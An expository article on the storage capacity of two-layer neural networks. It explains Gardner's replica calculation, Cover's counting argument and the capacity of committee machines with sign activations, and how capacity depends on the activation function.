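# Storage capacity of two-layer neural networks: how the activation function sets the number of random patterns a network can fit

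## Storing random patterns in a two-layer network

The storage capacity of a neural network is the largest number of arbitrary input–label pairs per adjustable weight that the network can reproduce without error. It measures memory, because the pairs follow no rule and the weights have to store them all. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trace the study of storage capacity to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, who in the late 1980s computed the capacity of a single artificial neuron with methods from the theory of disordered magnets. Later work extended the calculation to networks with a layer of hidden units between input and output. The capacity of these networks depends on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. As the hidden layer widens, the capacity keeps rising with some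 activation functions and levels off with others.

### The network

A two-layer network turns N input numbers into a single output, +1 or −1. In between lie K hidden units. Hidden unit k forms a weighted sum h_k of the inputs it receives and applies the activation function g to that sum. The network multiplies each result by an output weight v_k, adds the K products and outputs the sign of the total s:

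h_k = (w_k · x_k) / √n

s = (1/√K) · [v_1 g(h_1) + v_2 g(h_2) + … + v_K g(h_K)]

output = sign(s)

Here x_k is the list of the n inputs to unit k, and w_k is the list of its n weights. Only these weights are adjustable, and each w_k must have length √n, so h_k always has a variance of 1. This constraint matters a lot for some activation functions. If g is a smooth S-shaped curve, for example, doubling the weights has the same effect as making the curve steeper, so allowing weight lengths to vary would in effect allow the activation function to vary too.

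Five activation functions cover most of the behaviour that theorists have found.

- The linear function, g(x) = x, is a straight line and passes the sum on unchanged.
- The sign function is a step, −1 for negative sums and +1 for positive ones.
- The rectified linear unit or ReLU, g(x) = max(0, x), is flat at zero on the left and a straight line of slope 1 on the right, with a kink where the two meet. It is among the most common choices in modern deep networks.
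- The error function, erf(x), is an S-shaped curve that climbs smoothly from −1 to +1, like a step with its corners rounded off.
- The quadratic, g(x) = x², is a U. It is the only one of the five that falls before it rises, so that a strongly negative sum has the same effect as a strongly positive one.

The output weights v_k stay fixed because the theory applies to networks with far more inputs than hidden units, where adjusting the few output weights should make little difference (Urbanczik, 2002, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*). The values chosen for v_k depend on whether g is odd (g(−x) = −g(x)). The linear, sign and error functions are odd, so flipping the sign of v_k has the same effect as flipping the sign of every weight in w_k, and every v_k can equal +1. ReLU and the quadratic are never negative, so if every v_k were +1, s could not be negative and the network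 would label every input +1. For ReLU, *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina, 2019) therefore sets half of the output weights to +1 and half to −1, which has become the usual choice. An alternative is to subtract a constant from s so that its average is zero. *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that a zero average gives the largest capacity when the two labels are equally common.

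Most work in the literature uses one of two wiring patterns. In a treelike network, the inputs are split into K separate blocks of N/K, and each hidden unit receives one block. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all N inputs. Physicists call both "committee machines" because, with sign units and equal output weights, the output is a majority vote of the hidden units.

Practical networks are much closer to the fully connected kind, but most of the theory concerns the treelike one because it is much easier to analyse. Its hidden units share no inputs, so if the inputs are independent, the sums h_1, …, h_K are too, and s is a sum of independent terms. In a fully connected network, the hidden units receive the same inputs, so their sums are correlated whenever their weights overlap. The treelike network also serves as a model of a biological neuron whose dendrites form separate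 branches. Each hidden unit represents a branch that processes its own inputs before passing a signal to the cell body.

### Patterns, load and capacity

The task is to store P patterns. Each pattern has N random input values and a label, +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin. Some authors draw the input values from a Gaussian distribution, and others take them to be ±1 with equal probability. This choice doesn't affect the capacity of large networks, since a weighted sum of many independent inputs is close to Gaussian either way.

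A pattern counts as stored when s has the same sign as the label. Under a stricter test, the label multiplied by s must be at least a margin κ, so that a small disturbance of s cannot flip the output. Raising κ can only lower the number of patterns that fit. The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of g, because multiplying g by a constant rescales s but not κ. At κ = 0 the scale of g does not matter, and most published capacities are for that case.

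The load α is the number of patterns per adjustable weight. In a treelike network, the N inputs are divided among the K hidden units, so there are N weights and P patterns give a load of α = P/N. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all N inputs, so there are NK weights and α = P/(NK). For example, with N = 12 and K = 4, 18 patterns put a load of 18/12 = 1.5 on the treelike network and 18/48 = 0.375 on the fully connected one. Some papers instead define the treelike network with N inputs per hidden unit, which gives it NK weights. Urbanczik remarks that this difference doesn't matter as long as results are given as a ratio of patterns to adjustable weights.

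Each new pattern rules out some settings of the weights, and at some point none remain. In a small network the point at which this happens is largely a matter of luck. The simplest case, a single unit whose output is the sign of its weighted sum (a perceptron), allows an exact count of the labellings that some choice of weights can produce. The count assumes only that the inputs have no special alignment, and it gives the following shares of all possible labellings:

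| Inputs N | Load 1.5 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 10 | 91% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | under 0.000001% |

As N grows, the share rises towards 100% at load 1.5 and falls towards zero at load 3. In the limit of infinite N, it drops abruptly from 100% to zero at a load between these two.

The drop sharpens because chance fluctuations average out. The Gardner volume is the fraction of all weight settings that fit all P patterns. Its logarithm per weight differs from one random data set to the next, but Urbanczik argues that for the perceptron the variance shrinks like 1/N. In a very large network, nearly all random data sets therefore leave no suitable weight settings beyond the same load, the storage capacity α_c. A large network can almost surely fit the patterns below this load and almost surely cannot above it.

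The evidence for a sharp threshold is less direct for two-layer networks. The counting argument does not extend easily to them, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan say only that they expect a sharp threshold there too. Physicists generally assume one in their calculations.

Those calculations first take N and P to infinity together at a constant load, with K finite, and then take K to infinity. This order makes the mathematics manageable. When every hidden unit has many inputs, each h_k is Gaussian. When there are also many hidden units, s is Gaussian too, at least in the treelike network, and the activation function enters the calculation only through a few averages over Gaussian variables. When K is small, the calculation requires the full distribution of s, which can be quite different from a Gaussian. For example, each ReLU unit has an even chance of being off, so a treelike network with four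 of them gives s = 0 exactly for one random input in sixteen. With twenty units, this happens for about one input in a million.

This simplification limits the results to a particular shape of network. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, point out that K, although infinite, remains of smaller order than both N and P. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan suggest, on heuristic grounds, that the same values should hold when N and K grow together, provided that each hidden unit keeps many inputs.

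### Why the labels are random

Storage capacity is measured with random labels because they follow no rule that a network could learn. If the labels followed a rule, a network could fit a million examples by finding it, and the number of examples it fitted would be a poor measure of its memory. Physicists study that case separately in the teacher–student setting, where a second network generates the labels and the question is how well the first network predicts labels for new inputs.

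Experiments on trained networks support this. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 image-recognition networks from different random starting points on the same photographs with the same randomly assigned labels. After training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they made confident but conflicting predictions, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on new images as well.

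Even when the labels are random, photographs share edges and textures that can still influence how a network learns the labels. When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks had to be even wider. The storage problem corresponds to this harder version, in which both inputs and labels are random.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small GPT-type models on strings of uniformly random symbols, so that whatever a model retained had to be memorised. The amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storage capacity can also be expressed in bits per weight, since a coin-flip label carries one bit and a load of 1.5 therefore means 1.5 bits of label information per weight. The two figures are still not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues measured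 what training stored in the weights, while α_c is the most that any setting of the weights could store, whether or not a training method would find that setting.

### Typical labellings and worst cases

Storage capacity is a typical-case measure, which means the network must fit almost all labellings of randomly drawn patterns, but rare failures are allowed. Much of learning theory uses stricter standards. The best known is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest P for which there is at least one set of P patterns that the network can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with N inputs, the VC dimension is N. As the table above shows, a perceptron with 100 inputs fails on fewer than one in ten thousand labellings of 150 random patterns, but its VC dimension is only 100 because no set of 101 patterns can be labelled in every possible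 way.

A still more demanding standard asks for every labelling of every set of P inputs, usually on condition that no two inputs lie too close together. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, determine how large a deep ReLU network has to be to meet it. Let the P points lie in a ball of radius 1, at least δ apart, with C possible labels, and let W be the width of the network and L its number of hidden layers. For inputs of fixed dimension, they construct a network that stores any such data set with

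W² L² log W ≤ constant × P (log(1/δ) + log C).

The construction's first layer projects all the points onto a line. The next layers sort them into blocks and attach to each input two very long whole numbers, whose binary digits encode the positions and labels of all the points in its block. The remaining layers unpack these digits a few at a time, compare each position with that of the current input, and output the corresponding label when they match.

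Such a network has roughly W²L weights, so the number of weights grows only linearly with depth. If the width stays constant, and 1/δ and C grow no faster than a power of P, about √(P log P) weights are enough, and the number of patterns per weight grows without limit as P increases. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) had already reached nearly this rate and proved that it requires individual weights with a very large number of binary digits. This small number of weights also depends on having a finite set of labels. Yang and Yang show that the number of weights must grow in proportion to P if the labels can be any real numbers in an interval.

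These results are consistent with a finite capacity per weight in a two-layer network. The deep construction relies on unpacking over many successive layers, which a network with one hidden layer doesn't have. At a fixed depth, Yang and Yang's lower bounds allow at most a logarithmic gain.

Worst-case bounds are also too coarse to separate one activation function from another. They establish how network size must grow with P but not the multiplying constant, and many pairs of activation functions differ only in this constant. For instance, *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (2020) proves a single lower bound, of the order of the number of connections beyond the input layer, that covers step-like units, ReLU units and any mixture of the two. The same paper calls the typical-case notion "fractional" memory capacity and credits it to Thomas Cover, who introduced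 it in 1965. The constant can be calculated for this relaxed notion.

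## The linear activation: Gardner's volume calculation

With the linear activation, the hidden layer has no effect. The output simply adds up the weighted sums of the hidden units, and the total is

s = (w · x) / √N,

where w lists all N weights of the treelike network and x all N inputs. This is a perceptron. The only difference is that the network fixes the length of each block of weights, while a perceptron fixes only their total length √N. This doesn't matter in a large network, because the weights contribute the same term to Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's calculation in both cases.

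The capacity of a perceptron is 2. A short counting argument proves this, but only at zero margin and for a single unit. Gardner's longer 1988 calculation also covers positive margins and extends to nonlinear hidden units.

### Counting the labellings

A perceptron can produce a labelling if some plane through the origin has all the +1 inputs on one side and all the −1 inputs on the other. Let M(P, N) be the number of labellings of P inputs for which such a plane exists. The inputs can be any points as long as no N of them lie in a common plane through the origin.

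Now add one more input. Each of the M(P, N) labellings of the old inputs extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of its separating planes can pass exactly through the new input, because tilting that plane slightly puts the input on either side. The weight vectors of such planes are perpendicular to the new input, so they have only N − 1 dimensions to vary in, and they produce M(P, N − 1) labellings. Therefore

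M(P + 1, N) = M(P, N) + M(P, N − 1).

Urbanczik credits this argument to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. In the study of neural networks it usually goes by Cover's name. Starting from two labellings for a single input, the recursion gives

M(P, N) = 2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For N = 3 and P = 6, the count is 2 · (1 + 5 + 10) = 32. Six inputs have 2⁶ = 64 labellings, so the perceptron can produce exactly half of them.

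The share M(P, N)/2^P equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most N − 1 heads. When P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, and either the heads or the tails number at most N − 1, with equal chances. The share is therefore one half at load 2 for every N. The number of heads typically deviates from its mean by about √P/2, which becomes small compared with P as N grows, so the drop around load 2 sharpens. The share falls from 90% to 10% between loads of about 1.83 and 2.19 with 100 inputs, and between 1.98 and 2.02 with 10,000 inputs.

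### The volume of solutions

Gardner calculated the volume of the set of weights that fit all the patterns. Shcherbina and Tirozzi explain in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* that her original question concerned networks where every neuron feeds every other and a stored pattern is a state that the network holds unchanged. The conditions on one neuron's incoming weights do not depend on the other neurons' weights, so each neuron poses a separate perceptron problem. A positive margin lets the network return to a stored pattern after a small disturbance.

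The weight vectors of length √N form a sphere. As an integral over this sphere, the Gardner volume V is

V = ∫ dμ(w) Θ(s₁ − κ) Θ(s₂ − κ) … Θ(s_P − κ).

Here dμ(w) is the uniform probability measure on the sphere, s₁, …, s_P are the values of s for the P patterns, and Θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The product is 1 if w stores every pattern and 0 otherwise. The formula omits the labels because multiplying each input by its label turns every label into +1 without changing the distribution of the inputs.

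At κ = 0, each pattern removes half of the sphere. In the example with N = 3 and P = 6, the six planes perpendicular to the inputs cut the sphere into 32 regions, one for each labelling that the perceptron can produce. The other 32 labellings have zero volume. The regions together fill the sphere, so the average volume over all 64 labellings is 1/64.

The average volume is 2^−P at every load, because any given weight vector stores each random pattern with probability ½. The average therefore has no threshold at load 2 or any other load. At load 3, for example, it comes entirely from the tiny share of labellings that still have solutions.

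The average of V is misleading below capacity too. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains that V behaves like a product of many random factors, so its average can be very different from its typical value. Suppose that each new pattern multiplied the volume by either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average factor would be 0.5, but a typical sequence contains about as many of each, which multiplies the volume by √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 per pattern. After 100 patterns, the average volume would be about 10²² times the typical one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms is usually close to its average. Gardner therefore averaged log V, the natural logarithm of the volume.

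### Replicas

The average of a logarithm of an integral is hard to calculate directly. Gardner used the replica method. When n is close to zero, Vⁿ is close to 1 + n log V, so

average of log V = limit, as n → 0, of (1/n) · log(average of Vⁿ).

The average of Vⁿ is manageable when n is a whole number, because it is then the probability that n weight vectors, drawn independently from the sphere, all store the same P patterns. These vectors are the replicas. We find a formula that holds for n = 1, 2, 3, … and then let n go to zero.

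The case n = 2 shows how the averaging over patterns works. Two weight vectors w¹ and w² have the overlap

q = (w¹ · w²) / N,

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a random pattern, their values of s are two Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and covariance q. At κ = 0, both vectors store the pattern with probability ½ − θ/2π, where θ is the angle between them and q = cos θ. This is ¼ for perpendicular vectors and ½ for identical ones. The patterns are independent, so the probability that both vectors store all of them is this number to the power P.

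Most pairs of random vectors are almost perpendicular, and the share with overlap q falls off like (1 − q²)^(N/2). Multiplying the two factors gives

average of V² ≈ largest value, over q, of exp N[½ log(1 − q²) + α log(½ − θ/2π)].

For large N, almost all of the average of V² comes from values of q near the one that contributes most, which is about 0.44 at load 1. The average of V² is then about e^(0.147N) times the square of the average of V, or more than two million times for N = 100. Fluctuations this large again show that the average volume is far from typical.

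For n replicas, each pair has its own overlap. The same two factors appear: the share of sets of weight vectors that have the given overlaps, and the Pth power of the probability that n correlated Gaussian numbers all exceed κ. The patterns now enter only through the n(n − 1)/2 overlaps. This number does not grow with N, so a single set of overlaps again dominates.

### One overlap for every pair

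Finding that set is difficult in general. Since the replicas are interchangeable, the simplest guess is the replica-symmetric assumption that every pair has the same overlap q.

Under this assumption, the value of s in each replica splits into two Gaussian parts, one with variance q that all replicas share and another with variance 1 − q that belongs to that replica alone. For a given shared part, the replicas store the pattern independently, so n enters only as an exponent and no longer has to be a whole number. Letting n go to zero gives

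(1/N) · average of log V = smallest value, over q, of F(q), with

F(q) = ½[q/(1 − q) + log(1 − q)] + α ∫ log H((κ + √q z)/√(1 − q)) dγ(z).

Here H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x, and ∫ … dγ(z) is the average over a standard Gaussian z, which represents the shared part.

The formula now takes the minimum over q instead of the maximum. Urbanczik explains this by following the formula as n passes through 1. At n = 1 it doesn't depend on q, because q is the overlap between two replicas and there is only one. Near n = 1, the part that depends on q is proportional to n − 1, which changes sign there, so the overlap that gives the maximum just above n = 1 gives the minimum just below it.

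The first half of F is the entropy term, which comes from the number of available weight vectors. It is zero at q = 0 and rises to infinity as q approaches 1, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and close pairs are rare. The second half, the pattern term, falls as q rises because vectors that store the same patterns tend to be similar. The two effects balance at the minimum of F, which moves to a larger q as the load increases.

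The value of q at the minimum is the typical overlap between two solutions drawn at random from the Gardner volume. It also equals the squared length of the average of all solutions, divided by N. For κ = 0, q is 0.5 at a load of about 0.84, so two solutions are typically 60° apart. It reaches 0.9 (26°) at a load of about 1.70 and 0.99 (8°) at about 1.96.

The typical volume is also easy to compare with the average volume when q = 0.5. The argument of H is then z, so H(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1. This gives F = ½(1 + log ½) − α, which is −0.69 at load 0.84. The logarithm of the average volume is −α log 2 per weight, or −0.58 at the same load. With 100 inputs, the typical volume is therefore only about one thirty-thousandth of the average.

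### The point where the volume vanishes

As the load approaches capacity, the set of solutions shrinks towards a single point, q tends to 1, and log V per weight tends to −∞. The behaviour of F near q = 1 therefore determines the capacity.

Let δ = 1 − q be small. The entropy term is then close to 1/(2δ). In the pattern term, the argument of H is a very large number, whose sign depends on z. If z is below −κ, the argument is negative, H is almost 1, and its logarithm is almost 0. If z is above −κ, the argument is positive, and log H is close to −(κ + z)²/(2δ). Adding the two terms gives

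F ≈ [1 − α B(κ)] / (2δ), where B(κ) = ∫_{−κ}^∞ (κ + z)² dγ(z).

If αB(κ) is less than 1, F rises to +∞ as q approaches 1. The minimum then lies at some smaller q, and the volume, though exponentially small, is not zero. If αB(κ) is greater than 1, F falls to −∞ and no volume is left. The change occurs at

α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫_{−κ}^∞ (κ + z)² dγ(z).

At κ = 0, the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or ½, so the capacity is 2, as in Cover's count. For other margins, the integral is B(κ) = κG(κ) + (κ² + 1)H(−κ), where G is the standard Gaussian density. At κ = 1, this is 0.242 + 2 × 0.841 = 1.925, and the capacity is about 0.52.

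| Margin κ | Capacity α_c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

If w is chosen without regard to the patterns, s for a random pattern is a standard Gaussian number that may fall short of κ. The integral B(κ) is the average squared shortfall, counting patterns that reach the margin as zero. Since w has length √N, s is also the distance between the pattern and the separating plane, so a margin of 1 requires every pattern to lie at least as far from the plane as a random pattern's root-mean-square distance. This requirement reduces the capacity by about three quarters.

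### Steps that lack a proof

The agreement with Cover's count is good evidence for Gardner's method, but it tests the formula only at κ = 0. Several steps of the derivation are not rigorous.

The most obvious gap is the step from whole numbers to n → 0, because a function's values at 1, 2, 3, … don't determine its values elsewhere. For example, adding sin(πn) to the function changes it between whole numbers but not at them. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, although the replica identity requires the opposite order. It further assumes that all overlaps are equal, which is a guess.

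Averaging log V also causes a problem. At any load above 1, a random labelling has some chance of having no solutions in a finite network, which makes log V −∞. The average is then −∞, even though such labellings become vanishingly rare below load 2 as N grows. Urbanczik avoids this by giving each error a finite penalty, taking N to infinity, and only then making the penalty infinite. He also points out that the calculation takes capacity to be the load at which log V per weight diverges. This assumes that whenever solutions exist, their volume is typically no smaller than exponentially small in N.

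A subtler gap arises when the inputs are ±1. The derivation treats s as Gaussian, which fails for some weight vectors, such as those with nearly all their length in one weight. These vectors occupy a vanishing share of the sphere, but the solutions do too, so the exceptions can't be ignored just because they are rare. Urbanczik thinks it is reasonable to expect that they cause no trouble, but difficult to prove.

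### Why the formula is nonetheless proved

Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formulas for the volume and the capacity without using replicas. Their patterns consist of ±1 inputs, so the proof also settles the last of these doubts. It relies on the solutions forming a convex set when κ ≥ 0, meaning that every point on the shortest path between two solutions is also a solution.

To check this, take two weight vectors that store a pattern with margin κ. Since s is linear in the weights, it is at least κ everywhere on the straight line between them. The vectors along this line are shorter than √N, so they have to be stretched to return to the sphere. Stretching multiplies s by a number greater than 1, so s stays at or above κ if κ ≥ 0.

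With a negative margin, the last step can fail. Suppose κ = −1 and two perpendicular weight vectors both give s = −0.8 for some pattern, so both store it. Their midpoint also gives −0.8, but stretching it by √2 to reach the sphere takes s to −1.13, below the margin.

The first part of the proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski theorem from classical geometry. If parallel planes cut a convex body in N dimensions, the volume of the slice, raised to the power 1/(N − 1), is a concave function of the plane's position. The slices therefore cannot shrink and then grow again as the plane moves. The volume is this concave function raised to the power N − 1, so it has a single narrow peak if the function is curved enough. Shcherbina and Tirozzi ensure enough curvature by adding a term quadratic in the weights. They find that a randomly drawn solution varies by only a bounded amount along any fixed direction,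 although its length grows like √N. The overlap between two random solutions therefore varies by only about 1/√N, which proves the assumption of a single overlap.

Next they use the cavity method, which compares a system that stores P patterns with one that stores P − 1. Across the solutions for the other P − 1 patterns, the value of s for the extra pattern is nearly Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the pattern and a variance set by the overlap. The replica calculation has the same split into shared and individual parts, and both methods give the same equation for q.

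For this part of the argument, Shcherbina and Tirozzi replace the sharp test "stored or not stored" with a smooth curve, and they restore the sharp test in the final part. Restoring it was technically the hardest step, which they had not expected. An upper bound on the volume follows fairly easily, but the matching lower bound takes much more work. To avoid infinite logarithms, they also replace any volume below e^(−MN) with e^(−MN), and make the constant M large only at the end.

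*Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives a shorter proof of the capacity formula using Gordon's comparison of Gaussian processes. This proof also needs convexity for the lower bound on capacity, but not for the upper bound.

### What convexity rules out

Convexity prevents the solutions from splitting into separate clusters. If they did split, two random solutions from the same cluster would overlap more than two from different clusters, and no single q could describe both overlaps. Physicists handle clustered solutions with replica symmetry breaking, which allows the overlap to take several values.

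Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020), in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures*, prove a general version of this principle. They consider random vectors with bounded components whose probability density has a concave logarithm, a smooth counterpart of drawing points evenly from a convex set. If the components are interchangeable and the total probability weight doesn't fluctuate too strongly with the disorder, the overlap between two draws concentrates around a single value as N grows, as do the corresponding quantities for three or more draws. The theorem requires a smooth density, so it does not directly cover Gardner's sharp constraints, which Shcherbina and Tirozzi handled in their final step.

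Convexity also makes solutions easier to find. Annesi and colleagues note that algorithms can reach the perceptron's full capacity when κ ≥ 0. In a network without convexity, solutions may exist at loads where no practical algorithm finds them.

Small changes to the perceptron problem can destroy its convexity. With a negative margin κ, for example, each pattern cuts a cap out of the sphere, and the remaining region can break into pieces before it disappears. Gardner's formula then gives only an upper bound on the capacity. Stojnic's argument proves this bound for every negative κ, which confirms a conjecture of Michel Talagrand.

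Restricting every weight to +1 or −1 has a more drastic effect. There are then 2^N possible weight vectors, and on average 2^(N−P) of them store all the patterns. This average vanishes when the load exceeds 1, so the capacity can be at most 1. On the sphere, the capacity is the load at which the replica-symmetric overlap reaches 1, but here that load is 4/π, or about 1.27, which is above the limit. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard found that the capacity is instead the load at which the calculated number of solutions falls to one, about 0.83. Malatesta reports that two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights at that point. On the sphere, by contrast, the solutions merge into one at capacity.

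With a nonlinear activation, s is no longer linear in the weights, so convexity is lost even at zero margin and with continuous weights. With the quadratic activation, for example, reversing the sign of every weight leaves the output unchanged, so w and −w store the same patterns. The straight line between them passes through zero, which cannot be rescaled to lie on the sphere. Gardner's method still gives a capacity for such networks, but Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out that its replica-symmetric value is in general only an upper bound.

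## The sign activation: capacity that grows with width

With the sign activation, each hidden unit of a treelike network is a perceptron with N/K inputs, and the network outputs the majority vote of these K perceptrons, with K odd to rule out ties. Two groups extended Gardner's calculation to this network in 1992: Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky, in *Broken symmetries in multilayered perceptrons*, and Andreas Engel with four co-authors. Both found that the capacity keeps rising as the hidden layer widens, but that the replica-symmetric assumption, which is exact for a single perceptron, makes the calculated capacity rise much too fast.

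### How a majority vote stores more

A perceptron can store two random patterns per weight. If every hidden unit had to give the correct label for every pattern, the network could store only 2N/K patterns, a load of 2/K. But a majority vote requires only that more than half of the units be correct. With three units, two correct votes are enough, and a different pair of units can supply them for each pattern.

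In *Correlation of internal representations in feed-forward neural networks*, Engel calculated how the votes are distributed close to capacity. Before learning, all 2^K combinations of votes are equally likely, so half of the patterns already have a correct majority. Learning leaves the votes on these patterns unchanged and changes as few votes as possible on the others, giving each a correct majority of one. With three units, one pattern in eight ends up with three correct votes and the rest with two. Each unit is then right on 17/24 of the patterns, or about 71%, compared with only 55% when there are 25 units. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, but Engel expects the result to change little without it.

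### The replica-symmetric prediction

A perceptron's capacity is one divided by the average squared shortfall of a random pattern, as shown in the previous section. The committee's replica-symmetric capacity has the same formula, but the shortfall is different. When the committee's vote on a random pattern is wrong, the smallest correction flips just enough of the wrong units, starting with those whose weighted sums h_k are closest to zero. The squared shortfall is the sum of h_k² over the flipped units.

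With three units, exactly two are wrong for three patterns in eight, so one of them has to change. All three are wrong for one pattern in eight, so two have to change. The average squared shortfall is then about 0.248, compared with 0.5 for a perceptron, and the capacity is 4.02 instead of 2.

In a wide network, the correct side typically loses a wrong vote by a margin of order √K, so about √K units have to change. There are roughly K/2 wrong units to choose from, and the sums closest to zero are only about 1/K, 2/K, 3/K and so on in size. The squares of the first √K of these add up to about (√K)³/K², or 1/√K. The capacity therefore grows like √K, and keeping track of the constants gives

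α_RS ≈ √(72K/π).

For 100 hidden units, this is about 48 patterns per weight.

### The counting bound

Such a capacity is impossible because the number of patterns per weight can grow no faster than ln K, as Mitchison and Durbin had already proved in *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989). They derived this bound by counting labellings, as Cover did for the perceptron.

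Each hidden unit can label the P patterns in M(P, N/K) ways, where M is the perceptron count from the previous section, so the K units can produce at most M(P, N/K)^K combinations of labellings. Each combination fixes the network's output on every pattern, so the network can produce at most this many output labellings. To store almost all random labellings, the network must be able to produce nearly 2^P different output labellings.

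A unit has N/K weights, so P = αN patterns put a load of αK on it. For large N and a unit load of at least 2, ln M(P, N/K) is close to P·h(1/(αK)), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The condition on the capacity becomes

K · h(1/(αK)) ≥ ln 2.

For K = 1, this gives the perceptron's capacity of 2. For large K, the unit load is very high, h(x) is close to x(1 − ln x), and the condition simplifies to

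α ln 2 ≤ ln K + ln α + 1.

The bound therefore grows like ln K/ln 2, although the other two terms still matter at realistic widths. For K = 100, the load can be at most 11.6, less than a quarter of the replica-symmetric prediction.

For very narrow networks, the counting bound is weaker than the replica-symmetric value. With three units, the bound is 5.42 and the replica-symmetric value is 4.02, and with five units they are 6.43 and 5.77. Stojnic (2023), in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, proved that the replica-symmetric values are also upper bounds.

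The counting argument gives a loose bound because it counts every combination of hidden labellings as a different output labelling, when under a majority vote a great many combinations give the same one. A parity machine, which multiplies the hidden outputs instead of adding them, produces fewer duplicates, since changing any single hidden output changes the result. For that network, Barkai, Hansel and Kanter, in *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network* (1990), obtained a capacity of ln K/ln 2, the same leading growth as the bound. They had to go beyond replica symmetry because the replica-symmetric value grows like K².

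### Solutions that break apart

The replica-symmetric calculation fails because it assumes that all pairs of solutions have the same overlap. Physicists call the list of every hidden unit's output on every pattern an internal representation. The weight settings that produce a given internal representation form a cell. With the outputs fixed, finding each unit's weights is an ordinary perceptron problem, so each cell is convex. The full set of solutions is the union of all cells in which the majority of hidden outputs is correct on every pattern, and this union is generally not convex.

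Two neighbouring cells differ in one unit's output on one pattern. If the correct votes on that pattern outnumber the wrong ones by more than one, both cells contain solutions and the weights can move from one to the other. If the majority is only one vote, flipping a correct vote misclassifies the pattern, so the weights can't make that move and still fit every pattern. As the load rises, more patterns have a one-vote majority, which blocks more of these moves until the solutions separate into clusters.

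In wide networks, the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable at a load of about 2.99, according to Baldassi and colleagues. The prediction of 48 for K = 100 is therefore far beyond the range where its assumption of replica symmetry holds. With three units, the instability occurs at about 1.8. Barkai and colleagues confirmed in simulations of this small network that symmetry breaks well below capacity. They concluded that the solutions split into many separate regions of almost equal volume.

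One-step replica symmetry breaking allows for clusters of solutions by using two overlaps, one within clusters and one between them. For K = 3, it lowers the calculated capacity from 4.02 to about 3. For wide networks, Barkai and colleagues concluded only that the capacity still diverges, "probably logarithmically".

Urbanczik explains the slower growth. The calculation for wide networks treats the vote total as Gaussian, which is reliable only if two solutions differ in the votes of many units. In the one-step calculation, the distance between solutions in the same cluster shrinks exponentially in α². The number of differing votes is K times a quantity that shrinks just as fast, so it remains large only while α² is small compared with ln K. This suggests a capacity of at least the order of √(ln K), which is compatible with the counting bound.

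### Counting the cells

In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina obtained the growth law, including its constant, from the number of cells that contain solutions. This number should stop being exponentially large in N at capacity. Dividing the total volume of solutions by the volume of a typical cell gives an estimate of it.

The load on each hidden unit is αK, so the patterns cut its sphere of weights into pieces about 1/(αK) wide. A cell in the space of all N weights therefore has a volume of roughly (αK)^−N. When K is very large, ln K is much larger than ln α, so the volume is e^(−N ln K) to leading order.

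For the total volume, we can reuse the formula F(q) from the linear case with one change. The pattern term now depends on the covariance of a hidden unit's outputs in two solutions, the effective overlap. If the unit's two weight vectors are an angle θ apart, they disagree on a share θ/π of random inputs, so the effective overlap is 1 − 2θ/π. For nearly identical vectors, θ is close to √(2δ), where δ = 1 − q. The two solutions' outputs thus become identical much more slowly than their weights do, a consequence of the jump in the sign function. To leading order,

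F ≈ 1/(2δ) − πα/(8√2 · √δ).

In the perceptron, both terms were proportional to 1/δ, and the second exceeded the first above a finite load. Here the first term dominates as δ goes to zero at any load, so F always has a minimum, and the capacity is infinite if K is infinite. The minimum is at δ = 128/(π²α²), where F = −π²α²/256.

Dividing the volume e^(−Nπ²α²/256) by the cell volume gives about

e^(N[ln K − π²α²/256])

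cells. The exponent reaches zero at

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(ln K).

This estimate uses the replica-symmetric total volume, which is suspect beyond a load of 2.99. Monasson and Zecchina therefore also counted all the cells regardless of size, and found the same law. In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* (1995), they tested whether this second count is stable against the two kinds of replica symmetry breaking that are usually most dangerous. It is slightly unstable to one of them, but the instability shrinks like 1/K. They expect the law to be exact for very wide networks, though the stability test does not prove it.

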